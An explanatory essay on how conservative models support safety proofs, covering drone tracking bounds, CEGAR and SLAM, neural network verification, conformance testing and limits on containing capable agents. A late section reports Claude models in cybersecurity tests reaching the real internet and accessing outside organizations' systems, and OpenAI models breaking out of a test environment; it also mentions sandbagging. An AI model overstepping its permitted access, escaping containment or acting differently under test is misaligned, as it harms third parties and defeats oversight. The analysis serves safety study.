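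Speeding up is safe because the larger bubble contains the smaller one. Before slowing down, the drone has to get inside the smaller bubble, and on the way it may have to leave the larger one. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues give the example of a car circling a point at constant speed with its steering at full lock. It cannot turn more tightly, so it has to leave the circle before it can get closer to the point. They calculate a separate bound for slowing down. For a drone that can accelerate in any direction, this bound equals the larger of the two ordinary bounds.

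They also flew the method on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, with cameras tracking its position about 235 times a second. The drone stayed well inside its bubbles, even as they changed size. But their tracking model has only six dimensions and treats the drone's lean as something the controller sets directly, the same omission that made the hand bound unsound. The error may be minor, since a craft this small leans quickly. The flight can't confirm that, because its planner wasn't moving to evade the drone, and the proof has to hold for a planner that does.

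### Learned value functions

A neural network can replace the grid. In DeepReach, which *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) credits with starting this line of work, a network estimates V from a state and a time. Training samples many states and adjusts the network so that its estimate comes closer to satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation and to matching the known value where the calculation begins.

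Jeong, Gong and colleagues (2024) trained a network with the planner's speed as an extra input, so that the drone could adjust its speed and tracking-error bound continuously (*Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using DeepReach*). In a test with a simulated car, the average trip took 22 seconds, compared with 30 for switching between planners and 37 for the original method. None of the three methods had a collision in 20 runs, though that result is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence. A planner with no safety guarantee took 11 seconds but hit an obstacle in 35% of its runs. Jeong and colleagues found that the network's bound was larger than the grid's where they compared the two, and they left a formal guarantee to future work.

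The network's estimate can be too high in some states and too low in others. In tracking, an estimate that is too low makes the bubble too small. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often networks make errors on the unsafe side in a related problem, in which an aircraft must avoid a pursuer. DeepReach and a later variant did so in between a third and just over half of all states. Most of these errors were too small to change whether a state was classed as safe, but in a six-dimensional version of the problem, DeepReach classed 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe.

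Givens and colleagues changed the training to penalize errors on the unsafe side more heavily. That share fell to 0.06%, and the network erred on the safe side in 99% of states. When they left out a term that discourages excessive caution, the network classed every state as unsafe, which is sound but useless. With the finished version, the six-dimensional aircraft still collided in 2% of runs against a simple pursuer and 8% against a more skilful one, even when it started from positions known to be safe. The paper's theorem guarantees that an exact solution of the modified equation would be conservative, but a trained network only approximates one.

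Restoring the guarantee requires bounding the network's error and widening the bubble to match. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) use a solver to search the whole range of states for a point where the network violates the equation by more than a chosen amount. If the solver finds none, then no such point exists, and a theorem converts the chosen amount into a limit on the error in V. If it reports a point, which may be a false alarm, they train the network further around that point and check again. Their example is the accelerating point from the hand calculation, with two state variables and a network of 16 neurons. The last successful check took about an hour and a half. Solanki and colleagues say the solver limits the size of network they can check, and the networks of Jeong and colleagues and of Givens and colleagues are much larger,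 with three layers of 512 neurons.

For larger networks the guarantees are statistical. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, use a random sample to calculate a correction to the network's values. After the correction, they can say with a chosen confidence that at most a chosen fraction of the states the network labels safe are unsafe. This is useful but weaker than the claim in the pursuit game, because the fraction applies to states drawn at random, and an opponent trying to escape will steer toward the exceptions.

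### What the guarantee needs

Every method here relies on a tracking model that is no more agile than the real drone. Chen and colleagues state that they assume a perfectly representative model and perfect sensing. Checking whether a model matches the physical drone requires measurement. An error in locating a tree reduces the margin just as an error in following the path does.

The disturbances also need a known limit. The example allows 0.1 m/s of wind, which counts as calm on the Beaufort scale. If the limit were 0.3 m/s, the hand bound would rise from 0.21 to 0.37 m. The proof no longer rules out a crash if a gust exceeds the limit, though such a gust does not always cause one.

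Finally, the designer must be able to choose the drone's controller and let it override everything else at the edge of the bubble. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated the same flight with a standard controller, and the drone left its bubble near an obstacle. With the safety controller, it stayed inside. The bubble can stay at 0.81 m indefinitely because the controller keeps correcting the error. An automated car can't control the driver in the next lane, so the area that driver might reach grows the further ahead the car predicts.

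## Refining a model that is too coarse, in software and neural networks

In the earlier cases, engineers decided how much detail a model needed. DGUV's shorter safety distance, for example, depends on someone having noticed that a finer camera would detect the upper arm. Software verification tools can often find the missing detail automatically by examining the false alarms that a coarse model produces. Clarke and colleagues introduced this procedure, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), for hardware designs in 2000. In the longer 2003 journal version, they note that engineers typically simplified large designs by hand, which took a lot of creativity.

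CEGAR is a loop:

1. Build a coarse conservative model of the system.
2. Search the model exhaustively for the bad event. If it never happens, the system is safe and the loop ends.
3. If the search finds a failure, replay it on the real system. If the real system can fail in the same way, report a bug and stop.
4. Otherwise the failure is spurious. Add enough detail to the model to remove it, and go back to step 2.

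Every model in the loop is conservative, so a proof in any round holds for the real system.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate steps 3 and 4 with a system of twelve states, which the model merges into the groups 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12. Checking the model turns up a failure that passes through the four groups in order. The tool replays this failure by tracking every real state the system could be in at each step. The system can start in state 1, 2 or 3 and move to 4, 5 or 6, but from there it can enter the third group only at state 9. State 9 has no step into the fourth group, so the failure is spurious. The model allowed that last step because state 7, in the same group, does have one. The tool therefore puts 7 and 9 in separate groups. State 8 could go with either. Finding the best placement for such states is computationally hard in general, so the tool simply groups them with states like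 7, which may make the model larger than necessary.

The method was tested on a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. Even after Fujitsu's engineers had simplified the design by hand, its description was about 10,600 lines long, and two other model checkers could not handle it. The new tool simplified 144 of its roughly 350 variables, refined the model three times and found a bug that nobody had noticed.

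### A program that locks and unlocks

*Automatically Validating Temporal Safety Properties of Interfaces* (Ball and Rajamani, 2001) describes SLAM, a tool that runs this loop on C programs. The paper's example comes from a device driver, the software through which an operating system controls hardware. The driver must strictly alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock, which stops two parts of the system from changing the same data at once. A program that acquires the same lock twice in a row can end up waiting forever for itself to release it.

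With its details removed, the program has seven lines. The table shows what each line does in the program and in the two models that SLAM builds. Lines 4 and 5 run only if a request is waiting.

| Line | Real program | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | acquire the lock | lock becomes held; error if already held | same as first model |
| 2 | set old to count | nothing | "count = old" becomes true |
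| 3 | is a request waiting? | either answer | either answer |
| 4 | release the lock | lock becomes free; error if already free | same as first model |
| 5 | add 1 to count | nothing | if "count = old" was true, it becomes false |
| 6 | if count ≠ old, go to line 1 | go to line 1 or continue | go to line 1 only if "count = old" is false |
| 7 | release the lock | lock becomes free; error if already free | same as first model |

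The first model records only whether the lock is held. It does not track count, so it always allows the program either to go back or to continue at line 6. The search soon reaches a failure in which the program acquires the lock at line 1, finds no request at line 3, goes back from line 6, and acquires the lock again.

SLAM then checks whether the real program could follow that path. Line 2 makes old equal to count, and with no request waiting, neither changes before line 6. But line 6 loops back only if they differ. No input can satisfy both conditions, so the double lock is spurious. The contradiction also shows that the model needs to track whether count equals old.

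The second model also records that fact. If a request is waiting, the program releases the lock and changes count, so it reaches line 6 with the lock free and has to go back to line 1. If no request is waiting, it reaches line 6 with the lock held, continues to line 7 and releases the lock there. The program therefore always reaches line 1 with the lock free and line 7 with the lock held, however many times it loops, which completes the proof. The added fact also removes another false alarm in the first model, in which the program releases the lock at line 4 and again at line 7.

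Computer scientists call this technique predicate abstraction. A predicate is a statement about the program's variables that is either true or false, and the model discards everything about the data except whether the chosen predicates are true. A typical counter can take more than four billion values, but here one true-or-false fact about it was enough. When SLAM's theorem prover cannot determine whether a line makes a predicate true or false, the model allows both, so it stays conservative. In the worst case, the computation needed for the analysis grows exponentially with the number of predicates, which is a good reason to add only those needed to rule out a false alarm.

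The proof also assumes that no other code changes count, because SLAM treats a program as a single sequence of steps. If other code could raise count while this code was between lines 2 and 6, the double lock could really happen.

### Checking Windows drivers

Microsoft built SLAM into a product called Static Driver Verifier. The lock rule is one of many that a Windows driver must follow, and the 2009 release checked more than 210 of them. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, a retrospective by the tool's developers, reports that the tool found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers during the development of Windows 7, although Microsoft had already run all its other tools on those drivers. In a separate run, the developers checked 100 drivers against 80 rules. The 8,000 checks took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, and over 97% of them ended in a proof or a reported bug. The largest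 driver had about 30,000 lines of code, and SLAM could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines.

In *SLAM2*, Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010) report that a new version of the engine cut false alarms from 25.7% to under 4% for one large class of drivers, and to under 0.05% for a newer, simpler class. These percentages are harder to interpret than the underlying counts for the first class, because the 25.7% appears to be the sum of two rates with different denominators: 6% of all checks gave no useful result, and 19.7% of reported bugs were false.

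| | Old engine, old rules | Old engine, new rules | New engine, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 4,692 | 5,727 | 5,727 |
| No useful result | 285 | 123 | 187 |
| Bugs reported | 157 | 564 | 512 |
| Of these, false | 31 | 51 | 2 |
| Checks with a false bug or no useful result | 6.7% | 3.0% | 3.3% |

The new engine's bug reports were far more reliable, with only 2 of 512 false. But on the same rules, it failed to give a useful answer more often than the old engine. Ball and colleagues explain that the old engine's models sometimes left out steps that the real driver could take, so it "proved" some drivers safe without justification, which they call false verification. On 64 checks, the old engine reported a proof and the new one ran out of time or memory, so counting successful proofs would have favored the old engine. Ball and colleagues did not investigate each case, but they have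 strong evidence that those proofs were unsound.

They could see this only by comparing engines. In another comparison, the new version of SLAM found a real bug in each of eight checks that an engine called Yogi passed.

Engineers still write part of the model by hand. A driver calls on the rest of Windows, which is too large to analyze, so they write simplified stand-ins for the functions it uses. Ideally, each stand-in allows every result the real function could return. Lahiri, Lal and colleagues report in *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier* that using the tool on new classes of drivers without suitable stand-ins leads to false alarms. Refinement can't repair a stand-in that omits something the real function can do, because the loop adds detail only after a false alarm, and a missing behavior doesn't cause one.

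People also had to write the rules. In the early years, one senior manager complained, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." Microsoft later trained ordinary engineers and interns to write them, and some designers changed parts of Windows whose rules were awkward to express. Microsoft's certification program for current versions of Windows requires a different analysis tool, CodeQL. According to its *Static Driver Verifier* documentation, the company maintains the older tool for older products.

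### Why the loop may never end

The loop always finishes on a finite system because each refinement splits a group of states. At worst, it continues until every group contains a single state and the model is identical to the system. If the system is infinite, the splitting can continue forever, so the loop may never finish.

Suppose a program starts with x at 0 and keeps adding 1, and the bad event is that x equals −1. Assume x is an integer with no upper limit, so the bad event can't happen. The first model puts −1 in one group and every other number in another. The second group contains −2, so the model allows a step from that group to −1, and the tool reports a failure. Replaying the failure on the real program shows that x never gets from 0 to −2, so the tool gives −2 its own group. But the large group still contains −3, from which the model can reach −2 and then −1. A tool that separates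 one number per round will go on to −3, −4 and so on without ever finishing, although the single predicate "x is negative" would have completed the proof in one round.

SLAM looks for useful predicates by analyzing why each false alarm is impossible. That often works, but no method can always find the right ones, for the same reason that no program can determine every property of every other program. Ball and colleagues therefore set a time limit. When it expires, the tool has shown that the last failure it replayed was spurious, but not whether the program is safe. The retrospective reports that SLAM gives a definite result in over 96% of cases on large classes of drivers.

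The example with x also assumes that whole numbers have no upper limit. In many programming languages, adding 1 to the largest integer a variable can hold gives the most negative one. The program would then reach −1, and the short proof would be unsound.

### Merging neurons

The numbers in a neural network don't have readable names like "count" or "old", so it is less obvious what a simpler model should leave out. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, shrink the network by merging neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. To check that the network's output never exceeds some limit, they merge neurons in a way that never lowers the output. If the smaller network stays under the limit, the original does too.

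A small example has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

y = ReLU(a − 2b) + ReLU(2a − 3b)

To merge the neurons, take the larger of the two weights on each input. That gives 2 for a and −2 for b. Then add the weights on the way out, which are both 1:

ȳ = 2 × ReLU(2a − 2b)

Because a and b are never negative, the merged neuron is at least as large as either of the originals, so ȳ is never less than y. The highest value of ȳ is 4, when a is 1 and b is 0. This proves that y never exceeds 5, but not that it never exceeds 3.5. The original network gives only 3 for those inputs, so the failure is spurious, and the tool splits the neurons again.

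In a larger network, raising one neuron may increase the output along one path and reduce it along another. Elboher and colleagues first replace each neuron with up to four copies, so that each copy affects the output in only one direction. Copies of the same type in the same layer can then merge. Those that raise the output take the larger incoming weight, and those that lower it take the smaller one. After a spurious failure, the tool splits off the neuron that the merging distorted most on that input. The loop always ends because the network has a finite number of neurons to restore.

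Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 hidden neurons in six layers. From five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, a network scores five possible instructions, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Among other properties, they checked whether a network outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away, and whether the advice stays the same when the inputs change slightly. These properties concern only the advice, so proving that the aircraft never collide would also require a model of how both aircraft move.

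In most cases, the method was significantly faster than using Marabou, its underlying verification tool, alone. Merging as far as possible at the start was almost always faster than stopping early, although Elboher and colleagues had expected stopping early to save work. In the runs that finished, the final networks were not much smaller than the originals, with an average of 269 neurons, including inputs and outputs, compared with 310. The tool found little that it could leave out, whereas the lock program needed only one additional fact. *DeepAbstract* (2020) instead chooses which neurons to merge by grouping those that behave alike on a sample of inputs.

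### How large a network can be

Each ReLU neuron either passes its total on or blocks it, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Current tools avoid trying them all by calculating upper and lower limits for each layer, much like the intervals in the division example. If the limits are too loose to prove the claim, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as one where a particular neuron is on and one where it is off, and recalculates. Splitting into cases is also a form of refinement, but it leaves the network unchanged.

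An annual competition tracks the progress of tools for verifying neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The networks varied greatly in size.

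| Network in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Claim to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | all points in a box around a sentence's rewordings get the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ten rules about the advice |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | the label stays the same if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | the label stays the same after small changes to the image |
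| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | the label stays the same after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

Some of the original ACAS Xu problems took days, and a few never finished. The 2026 competition allowed about two minutes for each. But the number of parameters overstates what the tools can do, because some problems for the largest network involve changing a single pixel. The vision transformers use the same basic architecture as large language models, which have billions of parameters. The vision transformers' designers reduced them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

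A harder set of problems came from six image classifiers that researchers had trained to be provably robust. With 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems, the tool that went on to win the competition left 5% undecided overall and 14% undecided for one of the networks. The classifiers were also far from fully robust. One labeled 84% of test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66% that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 would not affect the answer.

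The organizers also test whether the tools are sound. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Some networks have known answers, and others have failures hidden where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a network is safe after sampling its outputs and searching for extreme values. Its description calls these results "high-confidence but unsound" because the sampled outputs are an under-approximation. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, was largely written by an AI. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Tests with known answers are useful for checking any verifier, whether people or an AI wrote it.

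The organizers confirm a failure by running the network on the reported input. Two programs that run the same network can round numbers differently, so an output very close to the limit may count as a failure in one and not in the other. The organizers therefore specify exactly which software runs the network.

### What is missing for a language model

CEGAR needs both a real system on which to replay failures and a formal statement of the bad event. For the lock program, these were the C code and the rule against acquiring a lock that is already held. For ACAS Xu, they were the network and an inequality between its output scores.

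For a large language model, the main thing missing is the formal statement. Nobody has a formula that separates texts that would help someone build a biological weapon from texts that would not, because the answer depends on what the reader already knows and can do. Without such a formula, the search in step 2 has no precise target, and after a replay in step 3 someone has to judge whether the output was really a failure. Companies that run closer tests when simpler ones can't rule out danger follow a looser version of the loop, with human judgment in place of the formula. A narrower requirement, such as "The model never prints this password", can be stated formally, but there the obstacle is the size of the network.

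A developer can replay some failures of a language model, because they have its weights and can run it again on any prompt, with the same random choices if necessary. This can confirm a failure that comes with a specific prompt, but dismissing a failure described only by its outcome requires showing that no prompt could produce it. SLAM's theorem prover did the equivalent for the double lock, but running a language model on thousands of prompts tests only some of its behavior. When the model acts through websites and people, even one failure may be impossible to repeat under the same conditions.

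The sentence classifier in the competition shows how much researchers currently have to leave out to state a formal problem about language. One of its datasets concerns people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which becomes a point in a 30-dimensional space. The researchers generate rewordings of the sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points, and check whether a small network gives every point in the box the right label. A proof covers infinitely many points, but not a new rewording that lands outside the box. The language model that converts sentences into numbers is not part of the network they verify.

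## When the real system does something the model left out

A proof about a model covers only the behavior that the model allows, so the drone's bound isn't guaranteed to hold in wind above the assumed limit. Somebody has to compare the model with the real system, which for a physical machine means taking measurements.

### Comparing a model with measurements

In robotics, engineers often test for reachset conformance. According to Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Althoff and Dolan introduced the idea in 2012, and Roehm and colleagues defined it formally in 2016. A test case consists of a starting state and a sequence of commands. The model conforms if, in every test case and at every moment, its reachable set contains every output the real system could produce. In symbols,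 for every test case m and time step k,

Y_real(m, k) ⊆ Y_model(m, k)

Nobody can observe everything the real system might do, so engineers run it many times and check that every measurement lies inside the set of outputs the model allows. A single measurement outside that set shows that the model is not conformant. Even if all the measurements lie inside, a later one could fall outside, so engineers can check conformance on samples but cannot prove it in general (Lützow and Althoff, 2024, *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*).

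When a measurement falls outside the range a model allows, engineers can widen the model. They start with an ordinary model that makes a single prediction, add an unknown error, and have a computer find the smallest limit on that error that covers all the data. Suppose a model predicts that a car will stop in 30 m, and four tests give 29.1, 29.8, 30.4 and 31.2 m. The smallest limit that covers all four is 1.2 m either way. The engineers don't have to find out whether worn brake pads or a damp road caused the difference.

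Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tried this on a test bench for car brakes, modeling a hydraulic unit purely from its inputs and outputs. They also proved that conformant models of separate parts combine into a conformant model of the whole. If a system has four parts and each comes in three versions, engineers need to analyze only the 12 part versions instead of all 81 combinations. After a design change, they have to widen the error limits or take new measurements, because the old data came from a different machine. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) applies the same check to robots that touch objects, using a model that switches between sets of equations.

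Because reachset conformance checks each moment separately, it can miss errors about the order of events. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, use the example of a pendulum at rest. In their model, a random jolt moves it a distance a to the left or right, and it is still there at the next measurement, so the possible positions at both measurements are −a and a. Suppose a real pendulum sometimes crosses from a to −a between the two measurements. Each measurement still lies inside the model's set for that moment, so the model passes, even though it could be used to prove, falsely, that the pendulum never changes sides.

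Trace conformance closes this gap by requiring the model to reproduce whole sequences of outputs. Simulation conformance also requires it to reproduce the internal states, as in the check on the traffic light. Reachset conformance is enough for a rule such as "the car never enters this zone". A rule that a device driver must never acquire the same lock twice in a row needs trace conformance, because it concerns the order of events.

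### What 99 good runs can show

Measurements can't prove containment, but they can put a lower bound on its probability in the next test. Suppose the largest error in 99 braking tests was 1.2 m, and engineers are about to run one more. If the 100 tests could equally well have come in any order, each has the same 1-in-100 chance of having the largest error. The new test's error can exceed 1.2 m only if it is the largest of all 100, so the probability that it stays within 1.2 m is at least 99%.

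This argument works for any pattern of errors, so statisticians call such guarantees distribution-free. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff derive such guarantees for their models, treating each test case and its measured run as a draw from one fixed distribution. The guarantee weakens as engineers fit more quantities to the data. With five adjustable limits, as many as five of the 100 runs may determine the size of the model's sets. The next run falls outside them only if it would have been one of those five, so the guarantee drops to 95%.

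The 99% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have made. If their set was unlucky, later runs will exceed its limit more often. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of future runs will exceed the limit, engineers need 299 runs. The 99% also applies to only one further run, and the chance that the next hundred all stay within the limit is 99/199, or about half. For a failure rate of one in ten million, engineers would need about ten million runs.

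All of this assumes that the new run is drawn the same way as the old ones. Tests on dry roads don't support a guarantee for ice, but engineers can fix that by testing on ice too. An agent that adapts is harder to handle. Suppose a goalkeeper notes that in 99 penalties a striker never shot more than two meters to the right of center, and decides to stand further left. The striker can see this and shoot further to the right. The penalties are then no longer interchangeable, because only the last shot was a response to the goalkeeper's new position.

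A language model with fixed weights doesn't learn from earlier tests in this way, but it can respond to signs that it is being tested, for example by sandbagging. Once a system is public, people also search for prompts that its developers never tried, so a low failure rate on the developers' own prompts may not last.

### When the worst step does not give the worst total

Engineers who can't tell which of several things will happen often assume the worst one. *Timing Anomalies in Dynamically Scheduled Microprocessors* (Lundqvist and Stenström, 1999) showed that this can be a mistake with computer chips. A brake controller, for example, has to finish each calculation on time, so engineers need an upper limit on its running time. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache and fetches anything else from slower memory. When engineers didn't know whether the data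 would be in the cache, assuming the slower case seemed safe.

Lundqvist and Stenström found that on processors that can reorder instructions as they run, the slower case for one instruction sometimes makes the whole program finish sooner. They named such effects timing anomalies. An example with four instructions shows how. One part of the processor runs A and D, and another runs B and C. B needs the result of A, and D needs the result of C. C can't start until time 2. Each part starts whichever of its instructions is ready first and finishes it before starting another. A takes 1 unit of time if its data is in the cache and 3 if not. B and C take 3 each, and D takes 4.

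| Instruction | Data in the cache | Data not in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
| B | 1 to 4 | 5 to 8 |
| C | 4 to 7 | 2 to 5 |
| D | 7 to 11 | 5 to 9 |

If A finishes early, B starts just before C, and D has to wait for C. An engineer who assumed the slow fetch would calculate an upper limit of 9, but the program can take 11.

Reineke et al. trace the effect back to Graham, who showed in 1969 that a scheduler that starts tasks as soon as it can may take longer overall when the tasks are shorter or when it has more processors. The problem also affects quite simple hardware. *Principles of timing anomalies in superscalar processors* gives examples in which each part of the processor runs its instructions strictly in order, and *Timing Anomalies Reloaded* (2010) finds an anomaly in the LEON2 processor.

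The seemingly cautious assumption of a slow fetch left fast fetches out of the model, although the real processor can make them. A sound model has to include both, so ten uncertain fetches can give 1,024 combinations. Lundqvist and Stenström judged that analyzing them all would take too much computation with the methods then known, and proposed changing the program so that anomalies could not occur. The rule for following another car avoids this problem because harder braking by the car in front always increases the gap that the rear car needs. Engineers have to show a similarly consistent relationship before they replace a range of behavior with its extreme.

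### A circuit that picked up a radio signal

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which a computer program evolved electronic circuits from ten transistors. The program set the switches that connected the transistors, scored the output of each physical circuit, and bred new circuits from the best. Layzell wanted a circuit that would oscillate steadily at 25,000 cycles a second without the capacitors that normally control the timing. Ten of the 20 attempts succeeded.

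Some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, and these signals were stable enough to pass the two-millisecond measurement. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial. The scoring had made this possible by rewarding any strong output, even noise. Layzell had included that reward because oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance.

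Other circuits relied on equipment around them. In earlier experiments, some stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope used to measure them, because it was part of their path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

A model that included only the transistors and switches would have left out the radio signal, and an engineer using it could have wrongly proved that the circuits had no outside source of oscillation. Bird and Layzell argue that every simulation has this weakness, because the experimenter decides in advance which interactions to include. Even a simulation with all the stray capacitance they expected in the physical circuits failed to oscillate. The evolutionary program had no built-in information about radio, but it found the signal by trial and error because it tested real circuits in a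 room full of radio waves.

### A test network with an open connection

Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models by having them break into computers on a fictional network to find a hidden piece of text. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reported that Claude had reached the real internet during such tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations. The instructions had told Claude it had no internet access, but after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests, the connection was open and neither company knew.

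Nobody had written a formal proof that the tests were safe, but the reasoning fits the three-line argument. The conservative model allowed Claude to do anything inside the test network, and nothing it did there could harm an outsider. The conclusion failed because R ⊆ M was false from the start. A route out of the network was already open, so Claude needed no unusual skill to get out. Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Trying to reach an outside address from a test machine is an easy conformance test, since a single successful connection shows that the network is not isolated.

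That test would not catch every escape route. Nine days before Anthropic's report, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, which a check of the known connections would not have revealed.

Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 test runs, but it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which came from that set. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or greater severity.

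In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic revised that explanation, concluding that Claude's reasoning was biased toward believing the systems were part of the exercise despite considerable evidence against it. Earlier safety tests had not predicted misbehavior this severe, and none had combined conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

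Anthropic then recreated one of the incidents in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted this way only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems. If Claude acts differently when it judges that a setting is real, the 99-run argument does not carry over from test runs to real runs. Anthropic calls designing tests that represent real use an open research problem.

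### A supposed limit on every computer

Some limits would apply to an agent however it was built or trained. If a task needed more computation than any computer could perform, an assessor could rule it out without studying the agent. For many years the Exponential Time Hypothesis seemed to offer such a limit. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is satisfied. A typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, was that for some number c greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

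In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that the exponent in the new algorithm's running time is roughly

n × log log n / √(log n)

up to a constant factor. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks as n grows. Using logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and about 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. It eventually falls below any fixed c, which contradicts the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found without human input.

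Computer scientists had believed the hypothesis mainly because so many people had failed to find a faster method. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, called that record "not mathematical evidence" in notes from about 2024, which appear in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow had written that nobody could be completely confident in such assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. The failed attempts tested what human researchers could find, and an AI was not part of that group. Gasarch reports that Anthropic also refuted two other widely held assumptions about hard problems, though only narrowly. In one case the exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992.

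A safety case that relied on the hypothesis would have lost its proof, though the danger in practice might not have changed. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use for such puzzles. The algorithm also doesn't speed up the best methods for some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

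The hypothesis would not have given assessors a usable number even if it had been true, because it didn't specify c. If c were 0.001, a puzzle with 10,000 variables might need only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, steps. An assessor would have needed a separate argument for puzzles of any particular size. Gasarch suggests a weaker hypothesis as a replacement, which is also unproven.

### Options that nobody has listed

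The radio signal and the software flaw that OpenAI's models exploited were both possibilities that somebody had left out. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, argues that people should expect such gaps when they deal with an agent smarter than themselves. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A novice is in this position when playing a strong chess program, because anyone who could predict the program's every move could play as well as it does.

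A smarter agent may also know facts that its modeler doesn't. In the essay's example on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, people in the 11th century want to cool a house. They could understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river. But if they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, they wouldn't see why it should work, because they don't know the physics behind it. Someone modeling such an agent can't list its options in advance and might not recognize the successful one even after seeing it.

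The novice does know that an ordinary chess program won't reach out and knock over the board. In a small enough game, such as tic-tac-toe, a person can work through every possibility and force a draw against any opponent. But Yudkowsky points out that every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated world, so the tic-tac-toe player can rely on a draw only if the opponent cannot act outside the game, for example by using its transistors as a radio transmitter. Yudkowsky also allows that an agent less capable than a person can be unpredictable if it searches where people have difficulty looking. The evolved circuits are better evidence for that point than for the claim about superior intelligence.

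The computer scientist Yampolskiy connects this unpredictability with Rice's theorem, which shows that no automatic tool can settle every question about every program. But a tool can prove properties of particular programs, as SLAM did for many Windows drivers.

The main reply to Yudkowsky is that some limits don't depend on listing the system's options. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so nothing an AI system does on Earth can affect the Moon sooner than that. No chemist, however clever, can turn lead into gold by a chemical reaction, because chemical reactions leave nuclei unchanged. There are also mathematical limits, and some of them are proven, unlike the Exponential Time Hypothesis. For example, an agent that can send only a single "yes" or "no" can choose between only two messages, whatever it knows.

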